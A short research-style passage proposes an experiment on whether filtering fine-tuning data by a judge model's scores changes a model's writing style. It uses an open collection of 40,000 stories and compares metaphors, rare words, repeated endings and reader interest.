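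Silverbook's open collection of 40,000 stories could be used to test directly whether filtering training data by a judge's scores changes how a model writes. Researchers could fine-tune one copy of a small model on the 4,000 stories that the judge scores highest, another on 4,000 chosen at random, and a third on 4,000 human stories of similar length. Each copy would then write new stories from the same prompts. Researchers could compare the number of metaphors, rare words and repeated endings, and ask readers who had seen ten stories from each copy whether they wanted to read another.
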